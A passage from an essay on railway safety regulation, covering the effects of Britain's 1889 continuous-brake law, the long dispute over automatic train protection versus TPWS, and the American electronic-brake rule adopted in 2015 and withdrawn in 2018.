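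Most companies moved faster. According to Hansard, Mundella said in August 1893, four years after the Act, that there had been "general compliance" everywhere except on the Highland. At the pace of the early 1880s, about seven percentage points a year, English companies would have needed nearly six years to fit the remaining two fifths of their stock. The Act therefore probably brought full fitting forward by about two years in England, and probably made more difference to companies like the Great Northern of Ireland, which had not begun.

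Railway companies used different brakes. According to Railway Wonders of the World's *The Vacuum Automatic Brake*, the London and Brighton, the Great Eastern and the North Eastern were among the companies that used the Westinghouse air brake. The London and North Western, the Midland and the English Great Northern were among those that chose the automatic vacuum brake. The Westinghouse had beaten every rival at Newark, but the Act let companies weigh stopping power against price and simplicity. Makers also had to compete, which weakened the old fear that a law would let one patentee double his price. But the Act did not solve the problem of through carriages.

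### What the accident figures can show

Railway travel became much safer over these years. *Railway Statistics* (Farnworth, 2024) reproduces figures from a 1903 magazine article. Accidents killed one passenger in every 17.9 million journeys between 1877 and 1881, and one in every 75.6 million between 1897 and 1901. These rates imply about 162 deaths in the first period and 73 in the second, although the number of journeys nearly doubled.

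The first period includes the fall of the Tay Bridge in December 1879, which killed an estimated 75 people on a train. No brake could have prevented it. If the figures count those deaths, the rate without them was about one in 33 million. Passengers would still have been more than twice as safe by 1901, but the improvement would be much smaller. A single accident can greatly change such small totals. Armagh alone killed more passengers than all the accidents of 1897 to 1901. The Spectator's *The Safety of British Railways* (1909) gives 18 passenger deaths for 1907 and none for 1908, though the companies had not changed their brakes in between.

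The figures also cannot separate the effect of brakes from the effects of the block system and interlocking, which the Board ordered at the same time, or from improvements companies would have made without the Act. Deaths per journey fell by about three quarters and injuries by only about two fifths. Better brakes could explain this by making collisions less violent, but so could stronger carriages. A better test would count only accidents that automatic brakes should prevent, such as runaways after a passenger train divides, and compare companies that fitted the brakes early with those that fitted them late.

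Reports of brake failures may also be incomplete. Scientific American's *The Mysterious Railway Disasters in England* quotes a driver who said he overran a stopping place because his brake did not work, and that an official told him he would lose his job if he said so. Other drivers claimed that such failures never reached the records. These stories are unconfirmed, and the drivers might have wanted to avoid blame, but the companies had the same motive.

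### Goods trains and railway workers

The brake clause covered only trains that carried passengers. Goods trains could keep using hand brakes, and British trains with hand-braked wagons ran until about 1985, according to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia. Fitting every goods wagon would have cost far more than fitting the carriages, and many wagons belonged to private owners. But a runaway goods train could hit a passenger train, and the men who worked on goods trains were at risk every day.

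Far more railway workers died on the job than passengers died in train accidents. In 1899, railway work killed 582 workers and injured 15,584, according to *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* (Esbester, 2006). The deaths were about forty times the average yearly number of passengers killed in accidents between 1897 and 1901. Companies also had less financial reason to protect workers than passengers. Esbester cites the legal historian Rande Kostal, who argued that court decisions effectively prevented injured employees from claiming compensation.

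The coupling clauses that Hicks Beach dropped would have helped these workers, who had to step between wagons to join or separate them. The buffers crushed some of them. The MP for Crewe, a railway town, blamed the opposition to the clauses mainly on the owners of private wagons. According to Hansard, Channing thought that a clause setting only a standard of safety might have passed. Dropping the clauses probably saved the rest of the bill that session, but it left the workers in greatest danger without this protection.

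The Act's main provision for staff required companies to report how many people in jobs that affected safety worked longer than a limit set by the Board, initially 12 hours. An Act of 1893 let the Board intervene when hours were excessive, and the Board later appointed two inspectors to investigate accidents to staff.

The Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act 1900 went further by letting the Board make general safety rules for railway work and give companies specific orders. Some officials were uneasy about this, including Colonel Sir Francis Marindin of the Board's Railway Department, who had told a Royal Commission in 1899 that more powers would take responsibility away from the companies. Directors had made much the same argument about brakes twenty years before. The Board used its new powers in 1902 and 1911 to require various mechanical improvements. In 1906 it also set up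 a committee to test safety appliances, with one member each from the Railway Department, the trade unions and the companies.

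## Train protection in Britain: a costly system refused and a cheaper one required

The brakes and signals that the Board of Trade ordered after 1889 still relied on the driver to see and obey each signal. A driver who missed one in fog could hit another train even if the brakes were excellent. Train protection is equipment that warns the driver or brakes the train in these cases. British railways argued about it for most of the twentieth century, mostly over whether it was worth the money. Few people in the industry denied that it worked.

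### The warning that one company adopted

On lines with mechanical signals, a distant signal showed caution if a stop signal further on was at danger, which gave the driver room to brake. In 1905 the Great Western Railway began to develop automatic train control, which repeated the distant signal in the cab. The Ministry of Transport's *Report on the Double Collision which occurred on 8th October, 1952* (1953) explains how it worked. At each distant signal, a ramp on the track pushed up a plunger under the engine. If the signal was clear, a small electric current in the ramp rang a bell in the cab. If the signal was at caution, the ramp carried no current, and the rising plunger sounded a siren and started to apply the brakes. Both continued until the driver cancelled the warning. An electrical failure also left the ramp without current, so the driver heard the siren rather than a false all-clear.

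The driver could still cancel the warning and carry on. At Norton Fitzwarren in 1940, a driver did not act on the warning, and 27 people died in an accident that the equipment should have prevented. The system also could not correct a signalman who cleared his signals by mistake, and the driver would then hear the bell for a clear signal.

In 1930 an official committee under Sir John Pringle, the chief inspecting officer, recommended that all the railway companies adopt automatic train control. Every company except the Great Western replied that it would cost a great deal and prevent few accidents. They preferred brighter signals and electrical controls that kept signalmen from making mistakes. They pointed out that the Great Western's design was already 20 years old and that newer ones were being tested.

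Some of the companies did act later. The London Midland and Scottish tried the magnetic Hudd system and from 1937 installed it on 37 miles of line to Tilbury and Southend. The London and North Eastern started work between Edinburgh and Glasgow after a collision at Castlecary killed 35 people, but the war stopped it. The Southern spent its money on colour-light signals instead. In 1947 the companies raised a new objection, that the work would take scarce skilled staff away from other signalling.

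By 1939 the Great Western had equipped most of its main lines and nearly all its engines with automatic train control, without any pressure from the government, and its trains used the system every day. Railway companies therefore could not say, as their predecessors could when they rejected automatic brakes in 1879, that nobody had enough experience of the system in ordinary service.

### What Harrow changed

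On the morning of 8 October 1952, an overnight express from Perth passed a distant signal at caution and two stop signals at danger in patchy fog. It hit a crowded local train standing at Harrow and Wealdstone station, north-west of London, at 50 to 60 miles an hour. A second or two later, an express travelling the other way ran into the wreckage. The two collisions killed 112 people. Lieutenant-Colonel G. R. S. Wilson, by then the chief inspecting officer, found that the Perth driver was experienced and had a good record. The driver would have had the distant signal in view for about four seconds, and Wilson could only suggest that the driver's attention had lapsed.

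Wilson went back through official inquiries from 1912 to 1952, covering 640 accidents and 1,416 deaths, to estimate what a warning system like the Great Western's would have prevented. He judged that warnings might have prevented or mitigated 66 of the accidents, about 10 per cent. Those 66 accidents caused 399 of the deaths, or 28 per cent, because a driver who misses a distant signal often reaches the obstruction at full speed. Wilson also estimated that much more expensive equipment, such as devices that controlled a train's speed or stopped it at a red signal, might have prevented or mitigated accidents accounting for 36 per cent of the deaths, only 8 percentage points more than warnings.

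These figures are upper limits, because some drivers would have cancelled the warning and some accidents would have been less severe but still fatal. Without the Harrow accident, the share of deaths would still have been 22 per cent.

The same records include deaths that might have been avoided if the companies had not refused. Wilson's list of accidents that warnings might have prevented includes five large ones, at Castlecary, Eccles, Bourne End, Goswick and Harrow, that happened after the Pringle committee reported. Together they killed 241 people.

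After Harrow, MPs asked why the rest of the country still lacked the Great Western's system. According to Hansard (1952), the Minister of Transport told them that no passenger had died in a train accident on the former Great Western lines between 1948 and 1951, while the London Midland Region had one such death for about every 18 million passengers it carried. These figures made the refusal harder to defend, though four years is too short a period to prove much. Hansard (1953) records James Callaghan, the future prime minister, blaming forty years of "inter-company jealousy".

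After the government nationalised the railways in 1948, their new managers accepted at once that the main lines should have a warning system, so jealousy does not explain the last few years of delay. They spent more than four years designing a new system because tests had shown two problems with the Great Western's ramp. Stray currents on electrified lines could make it ring the bell when it should not, and some electric trains had too little clearance to pass over it. The inspectors had urged the managers not to discard a proven system before looking thoroughly for a way to protect the ramp. Wilson did not criticise the decision, but he noted that the railways could have used the Great Western's system on other steam lines with little modification. Doing so in 1948 would probably have been better, even if the railways later had to replace it.

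Harrow therefore sped up a programme that was already under way. Wilson thought it would be wrong to press the railways to install the new design before its trials were complete, but he wrote that money should not stand in the way afterwards. The full plan would cost £17.3 million for 5,320 miles of route, with annual charges of £2.2 million. If it had prevented deaths at the rate Wilson estimated, just under ten a year, each death prevented would have cost about £230,000, or a little over £3 million at 1994 prices.

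The new design became the Automatic Warning System (AWS). Magnets on the track about 200 yards before a signal set off a bell in the cab for clear and a siren for anything else. If the driver does not cancel the siren, the brakes go on. Once he cancels it, a visual reminder stays in front of him until the next signal. But the siren is the same for yellow and red signals, so a driver who passes several yellows on a busy line repeatedly cancels the sound he would hear at a red. According to Dyer's *The future for UK train protection systems*, British Rail, the nationalised operator, took from the 1950s to the 1980s to install AWS throughout the network.

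### Automatic Train Protection and the decision of 1995

In December 1988 a wiring fault near Clapham Junction in south London kept a signal from turning red, and the resulting collision killed 35 people. Anthony Hidden, the lawyer who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1989 that British Rail equip a large part of its network with Automatic Train Protection (ATP) within five years, starting with the busiest lines.

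ATP supervises the driver continuously. Trackside equipment sends a computer on the train the signal indications ahead and the line's speed limit. The computer calculates the highest speed from which the train can stop in time and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it. If a train brakes at a rate *b* and has a distance *d* left to stop, that speed is √(2*bd*). For a train that brakes at 12 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, the limit is about 104 miles an hour at 1,000 yards from the stopping point and 46 at 200 yards.

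ATP could not have prevented the accident at Clapham, because it takes its information from the signals and the signal there was wrong. It also cannot help if a rail breaks or if staff have switched it off.

British Rail tried ATP on the Great Western main line and the Chiltern line from London, and found that it worked. But during the trials the government decided to privatise the railways, and people inside British Rail were already uneasy about the cost. In 1994 British Rail estimated that a network-wide system would cost a net £759 million over 20 years, according to Hansard (1996).

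On 30 March 1995 the Transport Secretary, Brian Mawhinney, announced that the government would not require automatic train protection (ATP). According to Hansard (1995), British Rail and Railtrack, which now owned the track, had advised him that the costs "far outweigh the benefits". The accidents that ATP would prevent accounted for about 3 per cent of deaths and injuries on the railways, excluding trespassers and suicides. The Health and Safety Commission, the official safety regulator, agreed and thought other investments would save more lives for the money. Mawhinney mentioned several, including a device to remind drivers stopped at a red signal not to set off, which might provide up to a quarter of ATP's benefits. The demand for ATP had come from a public inquiry, and the regulator sided with the companies, unlike in the dispute over brakes, when the regulator had wanted more than the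 companies would accept.

### What each death avoided would have cost

StrategicRisk, a magazine for risk managers, reports that British Rail expected ATP to save about 50 lives, at roughly £14 million each. At the time, officials valued preventing a death at about £700,000 on the roads and were prepared to spend up to about £2 million on the railways. ABCtales' *The Toss of a Coin*, a memoir of British Rail's safety programme, also gives £14 million, counting injuries as fractions of a death.

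*The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) compares the costs and benefits of ATP with those of the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), the simpler system that the government later required. The last row of the table, calculated from Evans's other figures, is the cost minus the savings on damage and disruption, divided by the number of deaths avoided.

| Over 20 years | ATP (1994) | TPWS (2002) |
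|---|---|---|
| Cost | £482 million | £550 million |
| Value of deaths and injuries prevented | £25 million | £59 million |
| Value of damage and disruption prevented | £32 million | £40 million |
| Safety benefit for each £1 spent | 12p | 18p |
| Value placed on preventing one death | £0.78 million | £1.25 million |
| Net cost of each death avoided | about £14 million | about £11 million |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. Evans discounted future costs and benefits by 8 per cent a year for ATP but not for TPWS, which makes ATP look worse. However, prices rose between 1994 and 2002, which makes TPWS look worse. He also thinks British Rail underestimated the cost of ATP. Still, the gap between the two systems is small by any of these measures. The government refused ATP, which returned 12p in the pound, and then required TPWS, which returned 18p.

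The strongest criticism of the 1994 analysis is that it left out the worst accidents. According to British Rail's report, quoted in *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004), the deadliest accident that ATP could have prevented was at Paisley in 1979, where seven people died. British Rail recognised that a far worse accident was easy to imagine, but concluded that there "seemed no ready way in which it could be quantified". The accident at Harrow, where a driver had also passed signals at danger, had killed sixteen times as many people as Paisley.

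Later events allow a rough check on how much this omission mattered. Between the decision of 1995 and the end of 2003, collisions near Watford Junction, at Southall and at Ladbroke Grove killed 39 people, all of whom a working ATP system would have saved. That is about four and a half deaths a year, where British Rail had expected two or three. If deaths had continued at the higher rate for 20 years, ATP would have cost about £8.5 million for each one avoided, still more than four times what officials were prepared to spend. Riddington and colleagues found a stronger case for ATP between Paddington and Didcot. They simulated 25 years of accidents a thousand times, including rare catastrophes, and the benefits of ATP exceeded its costs in over half of the runs. But they chose that line after the Southall and Ladbroke Grove collisions had happened there, and they argued for a higher value of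 life than Railtrack used. Their result is therefore better evidence for ATP on a fast, busy route than across the whole network.

### Southall, Ladbroke Grove and the Regulations of 1999

On 19 September 1997 a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall, west of London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The train had both AWS and the pilot ATP equipment, but neither was working. Staff had switched off AWS because of a fault that had been reported but not repaired. Such faults were occurring almost ten times a week on Great Western services. Great Western had not brought ATP into regular use, and Dyer writes that it had come close to abandoning the pilot scheme. ATP would have prevented the collision. The railway had already paid for the equipment, so the refusal to equip the whole network played no part in the deaths.

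In 1998 the Health and Safety Executive, which enforced the Commission's policy, decided to make TPWS compulsory. Ministers laid the Railway Safety Regulations before Parliament on 10 August 1999. The Regulations required ATP where it was reasonably practicable and TPWS everywhere else by the end of 2003 (Hansard, 2002). According to *Train protection systems*, a page by the present rail regulator, ORR, they also banned companies from running a train unless its protection system was in service, which dealt directly with what had gone wrong at Southall.

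The government needed a specific regulation because TPWS would probably have failed the ordinary legal test. British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which courts interpret to mean that employers must act unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. After privatisation, Railtrack owned the track, other companies ran the trains and others owned the carriages. Railtrack could not make the others install new equipment unless the equipment passed that test. As with continuous brakes, one company's equipment was of little use without matching equipment on the others' trains or track, and only a rule that bound all of them could ensure that they bought it together.

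On 5 October 1999, eight weeks after ministers laid the Regulations, a local train run by Thames Trains passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, near Paddington, and collided almost head-on with a high-speed train. Both drivers and 29 passengers died. The line was part of the ATP pilot scheme, but Thames Trains had decided in 1998 not to equip its own trains. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, called that decision "reasonable", according to the Railway Gazette, and on the cost estimates of the time it was. The Armagh disaster had led to a new law, but this time Parliament had already approved a rule that would have prevented the collision. Ladbroke Grove mainly sped up the fitting of TPWS, which the companies finished during 2003.

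### How TPWS works and where it fails

TPWS checks a train at two points instead of continuously. Two loops on the track before the signal form a speed trap. The first loop starts a timer on the train. If the signal is red and the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out, TPWS applies the brakes. Another pair of loops at the signal applies the brakes to any train that passes the signal at red, whatever its speed.

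Whether the train then stops in time depends on its speed, its brakes and the overlap, which is the stretch of clear track beyond the signal. Engineers designed the basic system to stop a train travelling at 74 miles an hour within a standard overlap of 200 yards, provided it brakes at 12 per cent of gravitational acceleration. Stopping at that rate takes about 510 yards, so the speed trap has to act a little over 300 yards before the signal. A train travelling at 125 miles an hour would set off the same trap but would still be going at about 100 at the end of the overlap. This is why TPWS would have prevented Ladbroke Grove but not Southall. About a third of British route mileage allowed speeds above 75 miles an hour, and many trains could not brake at the assumed rate. The enhanced TPWS+ adds loops further from the signal to catch faster trains.

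| System | How it works | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Great Western train control and AWS | Warns the driver before a signal and brakes if he does not respond | A driver who cancels the warning and carries on |
| ATP | Compares the train's speed with a safe limit all the way to the signal | A train following a false clear signal, or one with its ATP switched off |
| TPWS | Brakes a train that approaches certain red signals too fast or passes them | A train going too fast to stop within the overlap, or one passing a signal without loops |

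TPWS also does not fail safe. If part of it breaks, the brakes may not go on when they should, and the driver may not know about the fault. The Great Western's ramp was better in this respect ninety years earlier. The Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), an industry document, puts the chance that TPWS will fail when needed at 2 per cent. This figure includes cases where drivers reset the system after it stops them and drive on past the red signal.

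At the platform ends at Paddington, the cheaper system, TPWS, gives more protection than the Great Western's ATP against a driver who sets off while the signal is red, according to the rail regulator, ORR.

### The joint inquiry

Cullen and Professor John Uff, who had led the Southall inquiry, then held a joint inquiry into train protection and reported in March 2001. Some witnesses wanted to abandon TPWS and go straight to the European Train Control System (ETCS), a newer form of ATP that European law would require on many lines as companies renewed them. Uff and Cullen had considerable reservations about TPWS, which they expected to reduce the likelihood of deaths from trains passing red signals by about two thirds. But they concluded that cancelling it would not bring ETCS any sooner. They also advised against extending British Rail's ATP, which was old technology by then.

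They also wanted regulations requiring ETCS by 2010 on every train running at over 100 miles an hour. They accepted that any future form of ATP would cost many times what a cost-benefit analysis could justify, but found a general consensus for it. They considered public horror at large accidents a legitimate reason to spend more, but did not say how much more.

The industry replied in April 2002 that the inquiry's timetable would cost £75 million for each life saved, because TPWS was about to remove most of the danger and a better system would have much less left to prevent. It also argued that the accelerated work would cause more deaths than it avoided, by driving passengers onto the roads. *Train Protection*, a review for the Health and Safety Executive, also concluded that the timetable was inappropriate, but found many weaknesses in the industry's economic analysis. A 2009 study by Evans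 and a colleague cast doubt on the argument about roads. It found that if a similar safety measure raised fares, some passengers would switch to cars, but the effect on total deaths would be small. The government nevertheless dropped the timetable. The £75 million estimate may have been too high, but the argument behind it was sound.

### What happened after the companies fitted TPWS

Evans found no fatal accident of the kind ATP prevents between the fitting of TPWS and early 2012, a period of just over eight years. Before then, such accidents had happened less often than once every two years. If they had continued at one every two and a half years, the chance of eight years without any would have been about 4 per cent, or about 14 per cent at one every four years. The absence of such accidents is therefore good evidence, though not proof, that the danger fell.

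TPWS was one of three causes of the fall in risk in these years, according to the Train Protection Strategy Group. The others were an industry-wide campaign to reduce the number of signals passed at red and the withdrawal of older carriages that crumpled easily in a collision. The number of red signals passed had already fallen from 771 in 1994/95 to 596 in 1999/2000, before TPWS. Sotera Risk Solutions' *Risk assessment of the Chiltern train protection strategy* estimates that TPWS and the other measures together cut the risk from passing red signals by 90 per cent. *Train Protection Strategy* (2024), from the industry's own safety body, RSSB, credits TPWS with a 60 per cent reduction in a slightly wider group of risks that includes speeding and collisions with buffer stops. Both estimates come from models, since serious accidents are too rare to measure the reduction directly, but 60 per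 cent is close to what Railtrack and the joint inquiry had predicted. The industry's forecast of over 80 per cent in 2002 looks too optimistic.

By 2015 the remaining risk that TPWS could influence was equivalent to about two thirds of a death a year. The Train Protection Strategy Group calculated that it would be reasonable to spend only about £2.4 million a year to remove all of it.

The stopgap has lasted much longer than intended. RSSB expects the move to ETCS to take at least another 30 years and notes that the plan is not fully funded. In 2009 Britain had ATP on about 4 per cent of its track, compared with 90 per cent in Germany and 99 per cent in the Netherlands. Even so, Evans' figures for that decade show fewer deaths in collisions and derailments per mile run in Britain than in the European Union as a whole. Many things besides train protection affect that comparison, but it does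 not suggest that British passengers were in unusual danger.

Some accidents can still happen with any of these systems, because applying the brakes does not help much if the wheels have no grip. RSSB points to collisions at Salisbury in 2021 and Talerddig in Wales in 2024, where slippery rails contributed.

### Was the cheaper system the right choice?

Later evidence supports the decision not to install British Rail's ATP everywhere. TPWS removed most of the same danger, and the pilot ATP equipment on the Chiltern line is now obsolete. A national programme would have spent at least £759 million on a design that the European system was about to replace.

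The evidence that TPWS was a bargain is weaker. In 1999 Railtrack expected it to prevent about 65 per cent of the accidents at about 20 per cent of the cost of ATP, which would have made it three times better value. The cost then grew, partly because engineers equipped 42 per cent of signals, or around 13,000, instead of the planned fifth or so. On Evans' figures, TPWS cost as much as British Rail had expected ATP to cost. According to Hansard (2002), the government's 1999 impact assessment valued preventing a death at £2.65 million. Even at that value, the safety benefits of TPWS would have covered only about 30 per cent of its cost. Parliament was entitled to pay more to prevent this kind of death, but anyone who defends TPWS on those grounds cannot dismiss ATP simply because its costs exceeded its benefits. The better argument for TPWS is that the companies could install it within four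 years and that it did what its engineers said it would.

The delay between 1995 and 2003 may have led to the 31 deaths at Ladbroke Grove. When Mawhinney rejected ATP, engineers were already specifying the device that became TPWS, but the project slowed during privatisation and trials did not begin until 1997 or 1998. If the government had set a deadline in 1995 and told the companies to start with the most dangerous junctions, the signal at Ladbroke Grove might have had TPWS by October 1999. Nobody can be sure, because the trials had early problems that a deadline would not have removed.

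The earlier refusal of automatic train control probably did more harm. The system cost less for each death it might have prevented, and the five large accidents after 1930 killed about eight times as many people as Ladbroke Grove. Requiring it would also have been much safer, because the Great Western was already using its system fairly extensively in 1930, whereas a minister who ordered TPWS in 1995 would have been relying on an unfinished specification.

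## The American rule on electronic train brakes, adopted in 2015 and withdrawn in 2018

In May 2015 the US Department of Transportation required electronic brakes on long trains carrying oil or ethanol. It withdrew the requirement in September 2018, more than two years before the first deadline. Five of the seven largest North American freight railroads had already tried the brakes, and few people denied that they could stop a train sooner. People disagreed about how much the brakes improved on trains' existing equipment, and whether the improvement was worth the price.

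### How the brake sends its signal

American freight trains use a descendant of the automatic air brake, in which a drop in pressure in a pipe applies the brakes. *Train Braking* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the drop travels along the train. When it reaches the first car (wagon), that car's valve vents air, which passes the drop to the next car, and so on to the end. The drop travels slightly slower than sound, taking about five seconds to cover a mile. Until it reaches the cars at the back, they push against cars that are already braking, and the train can buckle.

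Electronically controlled pneumatic (ECP) brakes use compressed air to press on the wheels, as ordinary train brakes do, but an electric cable carries the braking command to every car at once. If a broken rail derails a train, the cars behind keep running into the pile until the brakes stop them. With quicker braking, fewer cars should reach the pile, and those that do should hit it more slowly, so fewer tanks should puncture and spill. ECP brakes also let the driver release them gradually, which ordinary air brakes do not, and show the crew whether the brakes on each car are working.

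American railroads already had cheaper ways to speed up the signal. One is a radio-controlled device on the last car that opens the pipe there in an emergency. Another, distributed power, uses extra locomotives, usually at the rear of the train, linked by radio. Both start braking from two ends, so the signal has half as far to go. The Department therefore had to show what ECP brakes would add to these, which is harder than showing that they work better than an ordinary air brake.

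### An industry that had once praised the brake

Railroads began testing ECP brakes in 1995. In 2006 the Federal Railroad Administration, the Department's railroad safety regulator, wrote that railroads and suppliers broadly agreed that air brakes had serious limits that small improvements could not remove. Booz Allen Hamilton's *ECP Brake System for Freight Service* (2006), a consultants' report for the regulator, called ECP brakes a tested technology. According to *The Railroad Industry Loved Modern Brakes and Safety, Until They Didn’t* (2023), an article on the campaigning news site DeSmog, the Association of American Railroads (AAR) proposed requiring ECP brakes on trains carrying nuclear waste because they shortened stopping distances.

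By June 2016, four of the five large railroads that had used the brake had given it up. Their earlier praise makes it hard to argue that the brake has no safety value, but it does not prove that the 2015 rule was worth its cost, since a few nuclear trains are much cheaper to equip than a national fleet of oil tankers.

### The rule and the two estimates of its cost

The rule followed a rapid increase in oil traffic and a series of fires. The worst was at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec in 2013, where an unattended oil train ran downhill, derailed and killed 47 people. A union official later said that electronic brakes would have prevented it, but their faster signal would not have helped because nobody was aboard to send it.

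The 2015 rule required a specific technique, electronically controlled pneumatic (ECP) brakes, on any train that had 70 or more loaded tank cars of flammable liquid and ran faster than 30 miles an hour. The requirement was to take effect in January 2021 for trains with at least one car of liquid in the most dangerous class, and in May 2023 for the others. A railroad could instead run its trains at 30 or below, or ask the regulator to approve another brake.

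GAO compared the Department's estimate of the cost over 20 years with AAR's.

| | Department of Transportation | AAR |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotives to equip | about 2,500 | 20,000 |
| Tank cars to equip | about 60,000 | about 133,000 |
| Staff to train | about 51,500 | about 78,000 |
| Total cost | $493 million | $3,042 million |

About two thirds of the gap comes from locomotives. The Department assumed that railroads would keep a separate fleet for oil and ethanol trains. AAR answered that railroads send locomotives wherever they are needed and so would have to equip most of them. Six of the eight experts who discussed this with GAO thought a separate fleet was possible, so AAR's total is probably much too high.

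The railroads also objected that a special brake would disrupt the exchange of equipment between companies, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of Transportation Repeals Controversial Rail Brake Rule* (2017). Victorian companies had the same difficulty with through carriages. American manufacturers had a partial solution in "overlay" brakes, which can work in either electronic or ordinary mode. But a South African expert and an Australian railroad told GAO that overlay systems tend to be less reliable because they have more parts that can fail.

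### Two models of a derailment

To estimate the safety benefit, the Department ran 414 computer simulations of derailments at various speeds and train lengths. It concluded that 19.7 per cent fewer cars would puncture on a train with ECP brakes than on one with distributed power. An AAR subsidiary ran 420 simulations with a different model, which counted how many cars would reach the point of derailment but did not simulate the pile-up. It found that on a 100-car train, ECP brakes would keep about 1.2 more cars from reaching that point than distributed power would, a benefit AAR called "marginal".

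The two results measure different things and are closer than they look. If 12 cars would otherwise have reached the broken rail, 1.2 fewer is a 10% reduction, and AAR's count does not reflect the lower speed of the cars that still reach it. The remaining disagreement was largely about whether brakes matter once cars have left the track. Six of the ten experts who commented thought they were unlikely to, though three of those six would not rule it out.

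The sides also disagreed about how much sooner ECP brakes act than ordinary air brakes, which a simple timed test could measure. AAR put the difference at about two seconds on a 100-car train. The Department cited a manufacturer's figure of 8.5 seconds for the last car of a 110-car train. At 50 miles an hour, a train covers about 150 feet in two seconds and over 600 feet in 8.5 seconds. The figures are not fully comparable, since cars nearer the front gain less than the last one, but the Department should have measured the difference itself before it issued the rule.

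### Reliability, and the missing records

All five large railroads that had used ECP brakes told GAO that the brakes were unreliable. Cables and connectors failed, and signals from one train sometimes made another stop. One railroad said a failure on an ECP train caused an average delay of about seven hours, compared with less than two on an ordinary train. The manufacturers replied that they had fixed the interference and that reliability was improving. Two Australian railroads and the South African expert found ECP brakes more reliable than air brakes, but many of their trains shuttle between a mine and a port and never exchange cars.

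The five railroads' operating records could have shown who was right, but only two railroads gave GAO extensive data. Regulators had let some railroads run ECP trains longer between brake inspections on condition that they reported on reliability and wheel wear. Federal Railroad Administration officials told GAO they never received any data. The Department explained that a 2008 rule had superseded two of the permits, and that data from the third would have come too late for the 2015 rule. Some railroads said they had run the trains in normal service and had not set out to collect data.

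Reliability mattered to the cost-benefit case because the Department expected ECP brakes to save railroads about $254 million in fuel, wheels, inspections and equipment. It estimated total benefits of $470 million to $613 million, depending on whether it counted rare disasters, so the rule would have failed the cost-benefit test without those savings. Fuel accounted for $121 million of them, based on an assumed saving of 2.5 per cent. That was less than half of the 5.4 per cent that Canadian Pacific had recorded on favourable terrain, but three of the five large railroads that had used the brakes told GAO they could not attribute any fuel saving to them.

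The slow voluntary uptake of the brakes is weak evidence that the savings did not exist, because the railroads would have gained most of the savings without owning most of the equipment. Tank cars accounted for three quarters of the Department's estimated cost, and shippers and leasing companies own most of them.

### What Congress ordered and what the reviewers found

In December 2015, seven months after the rule, Congress told the Department to have the brakes tested and its economic analysis redone, and asked GAO for a review. GAO found that the Department had given single figures for very uncertain quantities, such as future oil traffic, and had not published enough about its derailment model for anyone to repeat the work. A researcher in a joint project between government and industry had tried to repeat it and failed. The Department had also put the cost of each gallon spilled at $200.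 AAR said that this average included one extreme pipeline spill and would have been $110 without it.

GAO did not decide whose estimates were right, and it noted that AAR's had not gone through public review. The Department rejected all four of GAO's recommendations, which included collecting operating data from railroads. AAR said the report confirmed that the Department had "negligible data" (Vantuono, *AAR to DOT*, a railway trade magazine article). This criticism of the rule was largely fair, but the railroads had helped cause the shortage of data.

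The Act had called for much more realistic emergency braking tests, including uncoupling a train of 70 or more tank cars, which would have gone well beyond anything tried at Newark in 1875. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, were to run the tests. According to the Department of Transportation's *Electronically Controlled Pneumatic Braking* (2017), the Academies declined in March 2016, citing the tight schedule and a preliminary estimate from AAR that the tests would cost more than $100 million.

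The Federal Railroad Administration instead punctured one of the new tank cars, timed how quickly brakes acted, and fed the results into more simulations, while an Academies panel reviewed the work. *A Review of the Department of Transportation's Plan for Analyzing and Testing* (2017), a summary by the Academies' Transportation Research Board, reports that the panel found the Department's efforts to validate its model "incomplete and unconvincing". The panel could not say conclusively, on the evidence it had, how ECP brakes compared with other brakes in an emergency.

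That verdict was narrower than some people made it sound. The panel used only the Department's results and did not consider overall costs and benefits, or whether quicker braking might prevent accidents altogether, according to passages quoted in Vantuono's *NAS/TRB ECP study inconclusive*. Yet AAR's *ECP Brakes Fact Sheet* (2023) applies the words "incomplete and unconvincing" to the Department's whole approach to requiring the brakes. The panel had applied them to the validation of a model, and it did not find that ECP brakes work no better than the alternatives.

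### The figures behind the withdrawal

The Department's new analysis in December 2017 lowered the estimated benefits far more than the estimated costs. Both columns cover 20 years, with future sums discounted by 7 per cent a year.

| | 2015 analysis | 2017 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $492 million | $376–492 million |
| Safety benefits | $215–358 million | $48–78 million |
| Savings in running trains | $254 million | $83–120 million |
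| Total benefits | $470–613 million | $131–198 million |
| Benefits for each $1 spent | $0.96–1.25 | $0.35–0.40 |

The Department attributed the change mainly to lower forecasts of oil traffic. GAO (2017) had reported that the earlier forecasts for 2015 and 2016 might be too high. But lower traffic cannot explain the whole change, because it also means fewer tank cars to equip and therefore lower equipment costs. In the scenario with the most traffic, the cost of equipping tank cars was only about 15 per cent below the 2015 figure, while safety benefits were 78 per cent below the higher 2015 estimate. The tests had produced a lower figure for the brake's effectiveness, and the Department had also made a mistake.

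The Associated Press found the mistake in December 2018, three months after the withdrawal. Claims Journal (2018) reported that the economists had left out the most common kind of derailment, in which burning fuel damages property but does not kill many people. The omitted benefits were between $48 million and $117 million. The Department admitted the error but said that it did not change the result. That was true on its own figures, because costs still exceed benefits by about $47 million when the full $117 million is added to the most favourable scenario it published.

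Environmental groups had already appealed that October. Earthjustice's *Failure to Act on Pending Administrative Appeal of Trump Administration Rule Repealing* (2023), a letter that includes the appeal, argues that the Department never ran the tests Congress had specified, gave the public about two weeks to comment, and ignored a recovery in oil traffic during 2018. The complaint about testing is the strongest. More traffic would probably not have saved the rule, because it raises equipment costs as well as benefits, and the Department's high-traffic scenario still showed a large loss.

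In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, and contaminated air and water. Earthjustice wrote to the Transportation Secretary that month, complaining that the Department had not answered the appeal in more than four years, although its regulations required a response within 90 days. Earthjustice conceded that the 2015 rule might not have covered the train. It probably would not have, because the train carried mixed freight and the rule applied only to trains with at least 70 loaded tank cars of flammable liquid. The accident was a reason to ask whether the rule had been too narrow, but it did not show what harm the withdrawal had done.

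### Who had to prove what

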